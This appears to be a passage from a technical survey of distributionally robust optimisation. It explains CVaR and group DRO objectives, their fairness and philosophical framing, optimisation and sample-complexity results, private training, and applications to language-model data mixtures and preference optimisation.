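Dentcheva and Tian compared the method with an ordinary linear classifier on the Adult dataset and on predicting who has public health insurance. For the insurance task, they trained on Californian data and tested on eight states. The ratio in the table is the lowest group's true positive rate divided by the highest, so 1 means all groups have the same rate.

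| Data and groups | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, contextual | F1, ordinary | F1, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.781 | 0.787 |
| Adult, race | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.781 | 0.789 |
| Insurance, sex | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| Insurance, race | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.670 | 0.669 |

On Adult, both equality and F1 improved, even when 20% of the training examples had the wrong group label. An older method that limits the covariance between predictions and group did equally well for sex but not for race. The insurance results varied by state, which the averages don't show. With race as the group, F1 rose in five states but fell in Florida, Georgia and Texas. In Texas it fell from 0.675 to 0.639. A more equal ratio with a lower F1 is consistent with levelling down, though the shift in population could also explain it.

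CVaR can also help audit a finished model. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and finding the largest gap requires enough examples from each. In 2023 Lucas Monteiro Paes and colleagues proposed testing the CVaR of the gaps across groups instead. The number of examples needed then grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. The test needs fewer examples because it tolerates large gaps in a small fraction of groups, so it can miss a single small group that the model serves very badly.

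### Rawls, Harsanyi and the choice of alpha

Williamson and Menon connect the two ends of their CVaR objective to a debate in moral philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would adopt the difference principle. Once basic liberties and fair opportunities are secure, this principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, which resembles the worst-group rule. Rawls also described a version that breaks ties in favour of the next worst-off, which would select model 2 over model 3.

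The economist John Harsanyi started from a similar thought experiment but reached a different answer. He argued that people who do not know their place in society should assume an equal chance of being anybody, and therefore choose the society with the highest average utility. In 1975 he objected that judging every option by its worst outcome is absurdly cautious. Someone who did so would turn down a much better job in another city because the flight there might crash. Judging by the worst outcome also gives unlimited priority to the worst-off. In the running example, compared with model 2, the mixture of models 2 and 4 leaves the As worse off by a total of 20.6 and the Bs better off by a total of 0.9.

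Rawls replied that the cautious rule makes sense only when people have no reliable probabilities, can be content with the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives that include outcomes they could not accept. He also meant the difference principle for a society's basic institutions, not for each separate decision. A developer usually knows the groups' shares, which weakens the case for the worst-group rule. But if a loss of 1.0 stands for a missed cancer, the concern about unacceptable outcomes remains.

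Harsanyi's position does not automatically support ERM either, because it concerns utility and not the training loss. If the harm to a person is the square of their loss, the average harm is 0.208 under model 1 and 0.144 under model 2, so someone who cares only about the average would choose model 2. The choice also depends on how the average is weighted, even when harm equals loss. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 people has a lower expected loss under model 1 (0.28 against 0.36), while someone with an equal chance of belonging to either group has a lower expected loss under model 2 (0.45 against 0.55).

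CVaR corresponds to a person behind the veil who averages over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of positions. It limits how much others must give up for the worst-off, but it leaves out harm to anyone outside that fraction. Models 2 and 3 therefore tie at $\alpha=0.2$. Averaging CVaR equally with the mean loss breaks the tie, giving model 2 a score of 0.48 and model 3 a score of 0.56. If we treat each person's expected loss as one case, model 2 has a lower CVaR than the equal mixture of models 2 and 4 for any $\alpha$ above about 0.23 and, as before, a lower CVaR than model 1 for any $\alpha$ below 0.6.

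## Optimisation algorithms and the amount of data needed

After choosing an objective such as CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$, a developer has to minimise it, often over millions of examples, and needs enough data for a low worst-case loss in training to carry over to new people. Each step of ordinary training takes little compute because it can use a small random batch, whose average loss equals the full average in expectation. The worst-case loss over a small batch is lower in expectation than over the full dataset, and estimating the worst-case loss takes more data than estimating the average.

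### Why small batches misestimate a tail

In the running example, model 1 has a loss of 0.1 on group A and 1.0 on group B. If a batch consists of five people drawn at random, the worst fifth ($\alpha=0.2$) is one person, so the batch's CVaR is its highest loss. The batch contains a member of group B with probability $1-0.8^5=0.67$, so the expected estimate is $0.1+0.9\times0.67=0.71$, compared with a true CVaR of 1.0.

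| Batch size | Expected estimate, model 1 | Expected estimate, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Whole population | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The batch estimate of CVaR is never too high on average. CVaR is the minimum of a function of the threshold $\eta$, and for any fixed $\eta$, the batches give the right value of that function on average. But each batch uses the $\eta$ that minimises its own value, and the average of these minima cannot exceed the minimum of the average, which is the true CVaR.

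A biased estimate of CVaR can still lead to the right model. With a batch of one, the estimate is the loss on that person, so training reduces to ERM and selects model 1. With a batch of two, the estimate is already lower for model 2, although the estimates for both models are far too low.

### Four ways to minimise the worst case

Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which the final worst-case loss may exceed the lowest possible one. For convex losses, ERM on random examples needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient computations, however large the dataset. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare this with the cost of DRO on $n$ training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the costs are:

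| Method | CVaR | Chi-square ball of radius $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| All examples at every step | $n/\epsilon^2$ | $n/\epsilon^2$ |
| Joint descent on the model and $\eta$ | $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ | No guarantee |
| Direct min-max updates | $n/\epsilon^2$ | $nr/\epsilon^2$ |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ | $r/\epsilon^3$ |
| Lower bound for any method | $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ | $r/\epsilon^2$ |

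For CVaR with a million examples and $\alpha=0.05$, the factor multiplying $1/\epsilon^2$ is 1,000,000 for the full-batch method, 400 for joint descent and 20 for the multilevel method.

Joint descent uses the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, which turns CVaR into an ordinary average by treating the threshold $\eta$ as a variable. At $\alpha=0.2$, an example with a loss below $\eta$ doesn't change the model and lowers $\eta$ by one small step. An example with a loss above $\eta$ changes the model with five times its usual gradient and raises $\eta$ by four steps. The threshold settles where a fifth of the losses exceed it. Joint descent has no batch bias, but when $\alpha$ is small its progress is erratic, because most examples don't change the model and the rest change it a lot. For a chi-square ball, the corresponding formula has another variable that makes joint descent unstable, and Namkoong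 and Duchi found that the method failed to converge in practice.

Direct min-max updates alternate between improving the model under the current weights on the training examples and shifting weight towards examples with high losses. Because the algorithm must learn $n$ weights, one for each example, the computation it needs grows with the dataset. Its guarantee is as good as possible when the chi-square radius shrinks like $1/n$, but worse than the full-batch method's when the radius is fixed above 1.

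The simplest alternative is to accept the bias. At each step the developer draws a batch of $b$ examples, finds the adversary's weights within the batch and takes a gradient step with those weights. The DORO algorithm described earlier computes its worst case this way. For losses between 0 and 1, Levy and colleagues prove that the bias is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha b}}\ \text{ for CVaR},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{(1+r)\log b}{b}}\ \text{ for a chi-square ball},\qquad \frac{1}{\lambda b}\ \text{ for a chi-square penalty of strength }\lambda.$$

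A batch of $b$ examples has $\alpha b$ examples in its tail. The bias of CVaR shrinks faster, like $1/b$, if the losses have no gap near VaR. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bias at $\alpha=0.2$ is $0.4/(b+1)$, which is 0.07 for a batch of 5 and 0.008 for a batch of 50. Model 1's losses jump from 0.1 to 1.0 exactly at VaR, and its bias at those batch sizes is 0.29 and 0.10.

Multilevel Monte Carlo removes most of the bias without a large batch at every step. It computes the gradient from a small batch, say of 10, and adds a correction, which is the gradient from a larger batch minus the average of the gradients from its two halves. The algorithm picks the larger batch's size at random, choosing 20 with probability 1/2, 40 with probability 1/4, and so on, and divides the correction by the probability of the size it picked. On average, the corrections for all the sizes then add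 up, so with ten possible sizes the result matches the gradient from a batch of 10,240. The average step needs only 110 examples.

For CVaR, the number of gradient evaluations this method needs matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The chi-square ball is harder, because in some problems the batch gradient stays noisy however large the batch is. Levy and colleagues therefore minimise the penalised version and search over the penalty's strength at the same time. They leave open whether any method can close the gap between $r/\epsilon^3$ and $r/\epsilon^2$.

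### Small batches in practice

Levy and colleagues tested the methods by training linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. One task used Duchi and Namkoong's mixture of handwritten and typewritten digits, and the other used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. To get within 2% of the best objective value, the full-batch method needed 9 to 16 times as much work as batches of 50 to 5,000 examples on the digits, and 27 to 36 times as much on ImageNet. With a chi-square penalty on ImageNet, batches of 5,000 took about 17 minutes and the full-batch method took 380 minutes.

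These gains came from the plain batch method. The multilevel estimator was much slower, and with the chi-square penalty it did not reach the 2% target on either task during the experiment. Its corrections are rare and large, which makes the gradients noisy, and there was little bias for it to remove. Batches larger than about 10 gave nearly optimal solutions, except with the chi-square ball on the digits. Levy and colleagues found that the bias was as large as the theory predicts, but that the models minimising the biased and true objectives were more alike than they had expected. The running example behaves the same way at a batch size of two.

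The faster algorithms made it possible to try DRO on ImageNet, but the benefit there was modest. In the ten worst classes, accuracy rose by about 4 points and the logarithmic loss fell by 5% to 10%. Average accuracy fell by about a point, and the average loss rose by up to 10%. On the digits, the loss of the worst subgroup fell by 17.5% to 27% with almost no change in the average, though that subgroup's accuracy improved only slightly.

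### How much data a tail needs

The factor $1/\alpha$ applies to the amount of data needed as well as the computing. The lower bound for CVaR holds even for a method with unlimited computing power, because it is based on how many examples are needed to tell two similar populations apart. CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ can therefore require about 20 times as many examples as the average loss for the same precision, because, roughly speaking, only the 5% of the data in the tail are informative.

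PAC-Bayes bounds show the same effect. They apply to a predictor drawn at random from a distribution that the developer chooses after seeing the data. They limit its expected loss on the population to its training loss plus a term that grows with the KL divergence of that distribution from one fixed beforehand. Atbir and colleagues restate a bound for CVaR that Zakaria Mhammedi and colleagues proved in 2020. Apart from logarithmic terms, this bound depends on the number of examples $n$ only through $\alpha n$. If $n$ is 10,000, the training CVaR is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 20, then with 95% confidence the population CVaR is at most 0.27 for $\alpha=1$, where CVaR equals the average loss, and at most 0.76 for $\alpha=0.05$.

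That bound treats every example as its own group. Atbir and colleagues prove new bounds for labelled groups with several examples each, and for the wider family of risk measures described earlier. They also train models by minimising the bound itself, so each model comes with a guarantee. The bound for groups becomes uninformative as the number of examples per group approaches one.

For divergence balls, the amount of data needed depends on the parameter $k$ of the Cressie-Read family. Duchi and Namkoong prove that for bounded losses and $k>1$, the worst-case loss of the trained model exceeds the lowest possible one by an amount of order

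$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no other way of using the data has a better rate in $n$ over all populations.

| $k$ | $k_*$ | Error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2 or less | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | 5 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times as much |

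A smaller $k$ gives a wider set, which increases the error from missing a rare case in the data. If one person in 10,000 has a loss of 1 and everybody else has 0, the worst-case loss is the share of the weight that the adversary can give that person. This is 1% for a chi-square ball of radius 1, as before, and 2.6% for $k=1.5$ with the same $\rho$ of one half. A random sample of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and the worst-case loss on that sample is then 0, which is too low by 1% or 2.6% respectively. If the case is one in a million and the sample has a million people, the possible error falls to 0.1% for the chi-square ball but only to 0.5% for $k=1.5$.

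These rates apply to the least favourable population. For a fixed population in which the problem is smooth and has a single solution, Duchi and Namkoong show that the estimated parameters approach the best ones at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, and that developers can compute confidence intervals for them. The slow rates are therefore a concern for populations with rare, severe losses, which are also where people tend to want DRO.

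### How the cost grows with the number of groups

With labelled groups, the adversary sets only $m$ weights, but an algorithm that samples poorly can still waste most of its data. The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues samples each group equally often and multiplies the gradient by the group's weight. If there are 100 groups and nearly all the weight is on one, 99 draws in 100 barely change the model.

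In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) draw each group $g$ with probability equal to its current weight $q_g$, so the model's gradient doesn't need to be multiplied by the weight. They then multiply the drawn group's weight by $e^{s\ell/q_g}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $s$ is a step size. Dividing by $q_g$ compensates for how rarely low-weight groups are drawn, since a group with a weight of 0.1 comes up only a tenth of the time. The rule comes from a method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine they play.

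For convex losses, the number of examples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows with $m$ as follows. The last two columns give the factor that multiplies $1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring constants.

| Algorithm | Examples needed | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | $m^2\log m/\epsilon^2$ | 230 | 46,000 |
| Soma and colleagues, exponential rule | $m\log m/\epsilon^2$ | 23 | 460 |
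| Soma and colleagues, improved rule | $m/\epsilon^2$ | 10 | 100 |

Soma and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $m/\epsilon^2$, so only constant factors can still be improved. However, *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies a gap in the analysis. The losses that the weights respond to depend on the current model, and therefore on the examples drawn earlier, whereas the standard theory of such games assumes that these losses are fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues allow for this dependence in their proofs and obtain an upper bound of order $m\log m/\epsilon^2$. One of their algorithms draws an example from every group at each step, and another draws a single example per step.

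These counts assume that the developer can draw as many examples as needed from any group. In most datasets the smallest group runs out first. Suppose that the largest group has 10,000 examples and the smallest has 100. Learning from each group alone would give errors of order $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$ for the largest and $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$ for the smallest. If the algorithm draws from each group in proportion to its size, the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues for the smallest group is of order $\sqrt{10{,}000}/100=1$, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Their better method takes 100 steps, each using one example from the smallest group and 100 from the largest. The errors are then of order 0.11 for the smallest group and 0.02 for the largest, again without constants and logarithms, so sharing a model with the large group adds little to the small group's error.

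### Collecting data on demand

If a developer can collect more data during training, it makes sense to collect it from the groups on which the model still does badly. Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao analysed this idea, called on-demand sampling, in 2022. The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the classifiers, which is the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with ten inputs, for example, have a VC dimension of 11.

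Without adaptive sampling, the best known methods need about $dm/\epsilon^2$ examples, as if each group were a separate learning problem. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao reduced this to about $(\log|\mathcal{H}|+m)/\epsilon^2$ for a finite list $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers. For infinite classes, *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) posed the corresponding question as an open problem, because the best algorithms still needed far more data than the lower bound of about $(d+m\log m)/\epsilon^2$. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) closed the gap up to a small factor, with about $(d+m)/\epsilon^2$ examples. The number of groups is then added to $d$ instead of multiplying it, so for $d=1{,}000$ and 100 groups the numerator falls from 100,000 to 1,100.

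The saving requires collecting data in several rounds. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how many rounds are necessary. Its lower bound uses groups of unequal and unknown difficulty. For example, one group out of 100 might need 1,000 examples, ten might need 100 each and the other 89 might need 10 each.

| Rounds | Plan | Total examples |
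|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 from every group | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100 from every group, then 1,000 from the one still unlearned | 11,000 |
| 3 | 10 from every group, 100 from the 11 still unlearned, 1,000 from the last | 3,100 |

Haghtalab and colleagues show that when some classifier is perfect on every group, a number of rounds proportional to $\log m$ achieves nearly the full saving. In each round, their algorithm trains a classifier on the current mixture of groups, tests it on every group and raises the weight of those with too many errors. The final prediction is a majority vote of all the classifiers. If no perfect classifier exists, they need about $\sqrt m$ rounds, whereas the number of rounds in earlier methods also grew as $\epsilon$ shrank. For a hospital that can recruit patients only twice a year, the number of rounds would matter more than the total amount of data.

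### Training neural networks

Most of these optimisation guarantees assume that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is false for neural networks. The usual aim is then to find a point where neither the learner nor the adversary can improve much by making a small change. Such a point may still have a high worst-group loss.

Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, give an algorithm with a guarantee of this kind. It occasionally computes an accurate gradient from a large batch. Between large batches, it updates that gradient with small ones, by measuring how the gradient on the same examples changed from one step to the next. The amount of data it needs depends on a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 that describes how flat the adversary's objective can be near its maximum. For smooth problems with a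 stream of new data, the algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-\max(6\theta,3)}$ examples, where $\epsilon$ now measures the size of the remaining gradients.

In group DRO the adversary's objective is linear in the weights, which guarantees the flatness condition with $\theta=1$. Halving $\epsilon$ can then take 64 times as many examples, whereas it takes 8 times as many when $\theta$ is 1/2 or below. The theory also covers some non-concave objectives, which are common when the adversary changes the inputs of a neural network. But the condition must hold for every model, which would be hard for a developer to check.

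### The cost of privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person. Changing one person's record may change the probability of any training outcome by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small allowance. The standard method limits each example's gradient to a maximum length, which is called clipping, and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

Clipping works against group DRO, which protects a small group by enlarging its gradients. Suppose an example's gradient has length 0.5, its group's weight multiplies it by 10, and the maximum length is 1. Clipping cuts the result from 5 to 1, so the weight only doubles the gradient. The algorithm in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) avoids this by drawing more examples from the groups with high weights. Frequent draws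 would reveal more about the members of those groups, so the algorithm adjusts each group's maximum gradient length to keep the privacy guarantee the same for all.

They compared this with ordinary private training and with private group DRO that multiplies the losses. The privacy factor was $e$, or about 2.7. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Ordinary private training | Multiplied losses | Adaptive sampling |
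|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with few 8s | 20.4 | 62.8 | 75.2 |
| CelebA, predicting sex | 16.7 | 28.3 | 64.4 |
| Bank fraud | 0.9 | 44.9 | 46.3 |

Adaptive sampling also had the highest average accuracy over the groups on all three datasets. Its lead over multiplied losses on bank fraud is smaller than the variation between runs, and an accuracy of 46.3% on a yes-or-no question is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The guarantee covers a person's features and label, but not their group.

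Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and without clipping, the error from privacy noise adds to the error from random sampling, and both shrink like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. However, each step uses up part of the privacy allowance, so taking more steps requires more noise. Privacy also limits how far any one record can move the model. Over a long training run, a group's largest possible influence is therefore proportional to its size, and the other groups can overwhelm a very small one whatever weight the adversary gives it.

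## Use in training language models

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers and, for reasoning, rewards for solving problems. To use a worst-case objective, they have to define the groups at each stage. In pretraining, the groups are usually topics or sources of text. They can be groups of people when the model learns from preferences, and levels of difficulty when it is trained for reasoning.

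### Topics in a mixed corpus

Adding training text from one source can make a language model worse at predicting text from another. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, on new reviews. A model trained on the reviews alone had a perplexity of 32, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. Adding nine times as many news sentences raised the perplexity to 43, even though the training data still included every review.

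Applying CVaR to single sentences made performance much worse, with a perplexity above 80, because the worst sentences were garbled and unlike any real use of the model. Oren and colleagues therefore clustered the sentences into ten topics and applied CVaR to the topics. At $\alpha=0.2$, a topic with 4% of the data can receive up to 20% of the weight, but the adversary can't favour particular sentences within it.

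They also had to change the loss, because CVaR on the raw loss concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews even for an ideal model. They subtracted an estimate of each topic's difficulty, taken from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. This is close to minimax regret, with a rough estimate in place of the lowest achievable loss.

With both changes, perplexity on reviews fell by 5.5 points, half of the increase caused by the news data. It also fell by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, a source absent from the training data. When the training data contained only Yelp reviews, perplexity was about 2 points higher with $\alpha=0.2$ than with ordinary training.

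### Choosing a data mixture with a small model

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the training data for a large model instead of training that model robustly. Their groups, called domains, are sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and web pages. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a default mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The loss for each domain is the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's, with negative differences on single tokens set to zero. Record the average weight of each domain over the whole run.
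3. Draw a new dataset in those proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

Subtracting the reference model's loss from the proxy model's loss gives more weight to text that the reference model could learn and the proxy model has not yet learned. Using the proxy model's loss alone favours the hardest domains and gave smaller gains.

The main test used the Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, and an 8-billion-parameter model. Training two 280-million-parameter models to set the mixture took 8% of the compute used to train the large one. Average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 points, and the large model reached the default mixture's accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The table shows the large model's loss per token for different sizes of the small models.

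| Small models | Loss, worst domain | Loss, average over domains |
|---|---|---|
| None (default mixture) | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 70 million parameters | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

Every new mixture lowered the loss on all 22 domains, so the average loss also fell, but performance became only slightly more uniform. The worst domain's loss was 0.07 above the average under the default mixture and 0.06 above it under the best new one.

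The weights are surprising for a method meant to protect the worst domain. General web text rose from 11% to 61% of the mixture, and scientific papers from arXiv dropped from 10.5% to 0.4%, yet the loss on those papers still fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that what the model learns from the domains in between helps it on all of them.

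The proxy with a billion parameters favoured a different collection of web text and gave worse weights than smaller proxies, although larger proxies should give better ones. It also had a higher loss on all 22 domains than a model of the same size with ordinary training. A model of that size trained on the new mixture did better on 19 domains than one trained on the default mixture. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying losses by weights works less well than changing how often each domain appears, which agrees with the advantage of sampling over weighting described in earlier sections.

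### Later work on data mixtures

The gains have not appeared in every test. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods for choosing the mixture against a baseline of equal shares, using models with 160 million parameters and six combinations of sources. DoReMi beat equal shares in three of the six. Its worst result was on web text, code and Wikipedia, where its perplexity was 6.9 points higher than the baseline's 41.6. None of the earlier methods beat equal shares in all six cases.

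Chen and colleagues trace the failures to the way each method predicts the effect of more data. DoReMi in effect assumes that training on one domain lowers the loss on that domain only, but in practice training on books also helps with encyclopaedia articles, and training on web text helps with most domains. Their method, which estimates these cross-effects during training, beat equal shares in all six cases, though by only 0.27 points on average. They scored every method by its average perplexity over domains, which is a fair test of usefulness but doesn't match DoReMi's goal, since DoReMi is designed to improve performance on the worst domain.

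In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose the training mixture by its predicted loss on web text rather than by the worst case. They trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts this loss from the mixture, and used the best predicted mixture for a large model. The method matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the computing. It assumes that mixtures rank the same for small and large models, and in their tests the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97 at a billion parameters.

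Papers disagree on whether a mixture tuned on a small model still works at larger scales. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that larger models do best with more factual text and less mathematics and code, so the mixture may not transfer. *FastMix* (2026) cites theory and experiments that support the transfer. DoReMi remains a standard baseline, for example in *CausalMix* (2026), but most of its successors minimise a predicted average or target loss. Group DRO is now one of many options for choosing data mixtures.

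### The preference loss

After pretraining, developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains on these comparisons directly. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same probability before this training. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the margin is

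$$m=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The margin is zero before training and grows as the model shifts towards the preferred answer. A margin of $m$ amounts to predicting that people prefer $y^+$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

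Suppose 90 of 100 people prefer answer X to answer Y and the other 10 prefer Y. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts 90% for X, a margin of $\log 9=2.2$, which gives a loss of 0.11 for each person in the majority and 2.30 for each person in the minority. If the majority and minority are labelled as groups, group DRO moves the margin back to zero, where both have a loss of 0.69. This raises the average loss from 0.33 to 0.69. The trade-off between groups is steepest in this case because whatever helps one group on this prompt hurts the other.

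### Groups of people who disagree

In 2024, Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues applied group DRO to DPO and a related loss, and called the result group robust preference optimisation (GRPO). GRPO usually stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning method whose "group" is a set of answers the model writes to one question. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on survey answers from different countries, treating each country as a group. The loss for the worst-off country fell, and losses became more similar across countries.

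MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published in the same year, does not require knowing who belongs to which group. It sorts the comparisons into clusters with similar preferences, learns a separate reward model (a model that scores answers) for each cluster, and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the clusters' expected rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, and reported that the minority's win rate rose by more than 33% with no loss to the majority, while the average win rate rose by more than 16%. The minority can gain this much without loss to the majority only if the groups' preferences are compatible, as when one group wants cheerful text and another wants short text. Such a gain is impossible in the example with X and Y because the preferences there conflict.

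### Shifts in groups, prompts and preferences

In 2025, Zaiyan Xu and colleagues put an uncertainty set around the whole distribution of comparisons, without using group labels. Their Kullback-Leibler version gives each comparison a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. Their Wasserstein version penalises a model whose loss changes sharply when an example changes slightly.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, separate three kinds of shift and give each its own radius. The adversary can change the groups' shares within a limit. It can move the numerical representation of a prompt, at a cost given by the squared distance. And it can reverse up to a fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels, which turns the loss into

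$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(m,0).$$

In ordinary DPO, raising the margin on a comparison always lowers its loss. Here the loss is lowest at a finite margin, $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ for $\rho$ below one half. With $\rho=0.05$ this margin is 2.9, at which the model assigns the preference a probability of 95%.

Jian and Yang tested the method on texts that express emotions, using Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the Qwen model ranked correctly, before and after all three kinds of shift.

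| Training | No shift, average | No shift, worst group | All shifts, average | All shifts, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Wasserstein DPO (Xu and colleagues) | 84.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| Groups only | 84.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| Prompts only | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Preferences only | 85.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| All three levels | 87.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

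The groups-only version, which is the method of Ramesh and colleagues, did not improve results for the worst group here. Under combined shift, moving the prompts alone produced about two thirds of the full method's gain in average accuracy and nearly all of its gain for the worst group. On Llama, Wasserstein DPO did worse than plain DPO under combined shift, by 0.7 points on average and 1.4 points for the worst group, so its benefit depends on the model.

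This is weak evidence about people, because the six groups were clusters of similar texts and the preferences came from reward functions. In a separate test with Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest model's score for following instructions rose from 75.4 to 79.6 at the best setting of $\rho$, while scores on five other benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points.

Another approach treats the preference probabilities themselves as uncertain. If 52% of people prefer X to Y, a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.0008 around that figure includes a 50% tie; if 80% prefer X, the radius must be 0.22 to include one. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use one such ball to cover all pairs of answers together, and train a model to win as often as possible against the strongest rival answers under the worst probabilities in the ball.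 This reduces the incentive to rely entirely on an answer that only a slim majority prefers. In a summarisation task, outside language models acting as judges preferred the robust model to the non-robust version in five of six configurations.

### Caution when choosing an answer

A developer can also leave the model as it is and be cautious about which of its answers to show. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, have a model write several answers and score each by

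$$-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the rating of a randomly chosen person and $\beta$ now sets the degree of caution. If we count a low rating as a high loss, this is the entropic risk measure with its sign reversed. Suppose three people rate one answer 9 and a fourth rates it 1, while all four rate another answer 6. The first has the higher mean, 7. At $\beta=0.1$ it also has the higher score, 6.3 against 6, but at $\beta=0.2$ its score is 5.6 and the rule picks the second.

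A variant picks, from the answers whose score is within a small tolerance of the best, the one with the least disagreement. This last step is not monotone, because it can reject an answer with more spread-out ratings even if one person likes it more than the chosen one and nobody likes it less. The harm is small because the chosen answer's score is below the best by at most the tolerance.

Zou and colleagues had several people rate the chosen answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions. These raters were different from those whose ratings guided the choice. Higher ratings are better, and the "worst tenth" is the average rating over the 10% of prompts with the lowest ratings.

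| Rule | All prompts, mean | All prompts, worst tenth | Most disputed fifth, mean | Most disputed fifth, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean rating | 7.56 | 6.73 | 7.62 | 6.10 |
| Entropic score | 7.84 | 7.36 | 8.18 | 7.43 |
| Entropic score, then least disagreement | 8.08 | 7.62 | 8.34 | 7.60 |

A cautious rule can achieve a higher mean score than picking the answer with the highest mean, probably because a top mean among a few raters is often partly due to luck, which does not carry over to new raters. When reward models did the scoring, for Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the variant lowered the mean score by 1.5% to 3.3%.

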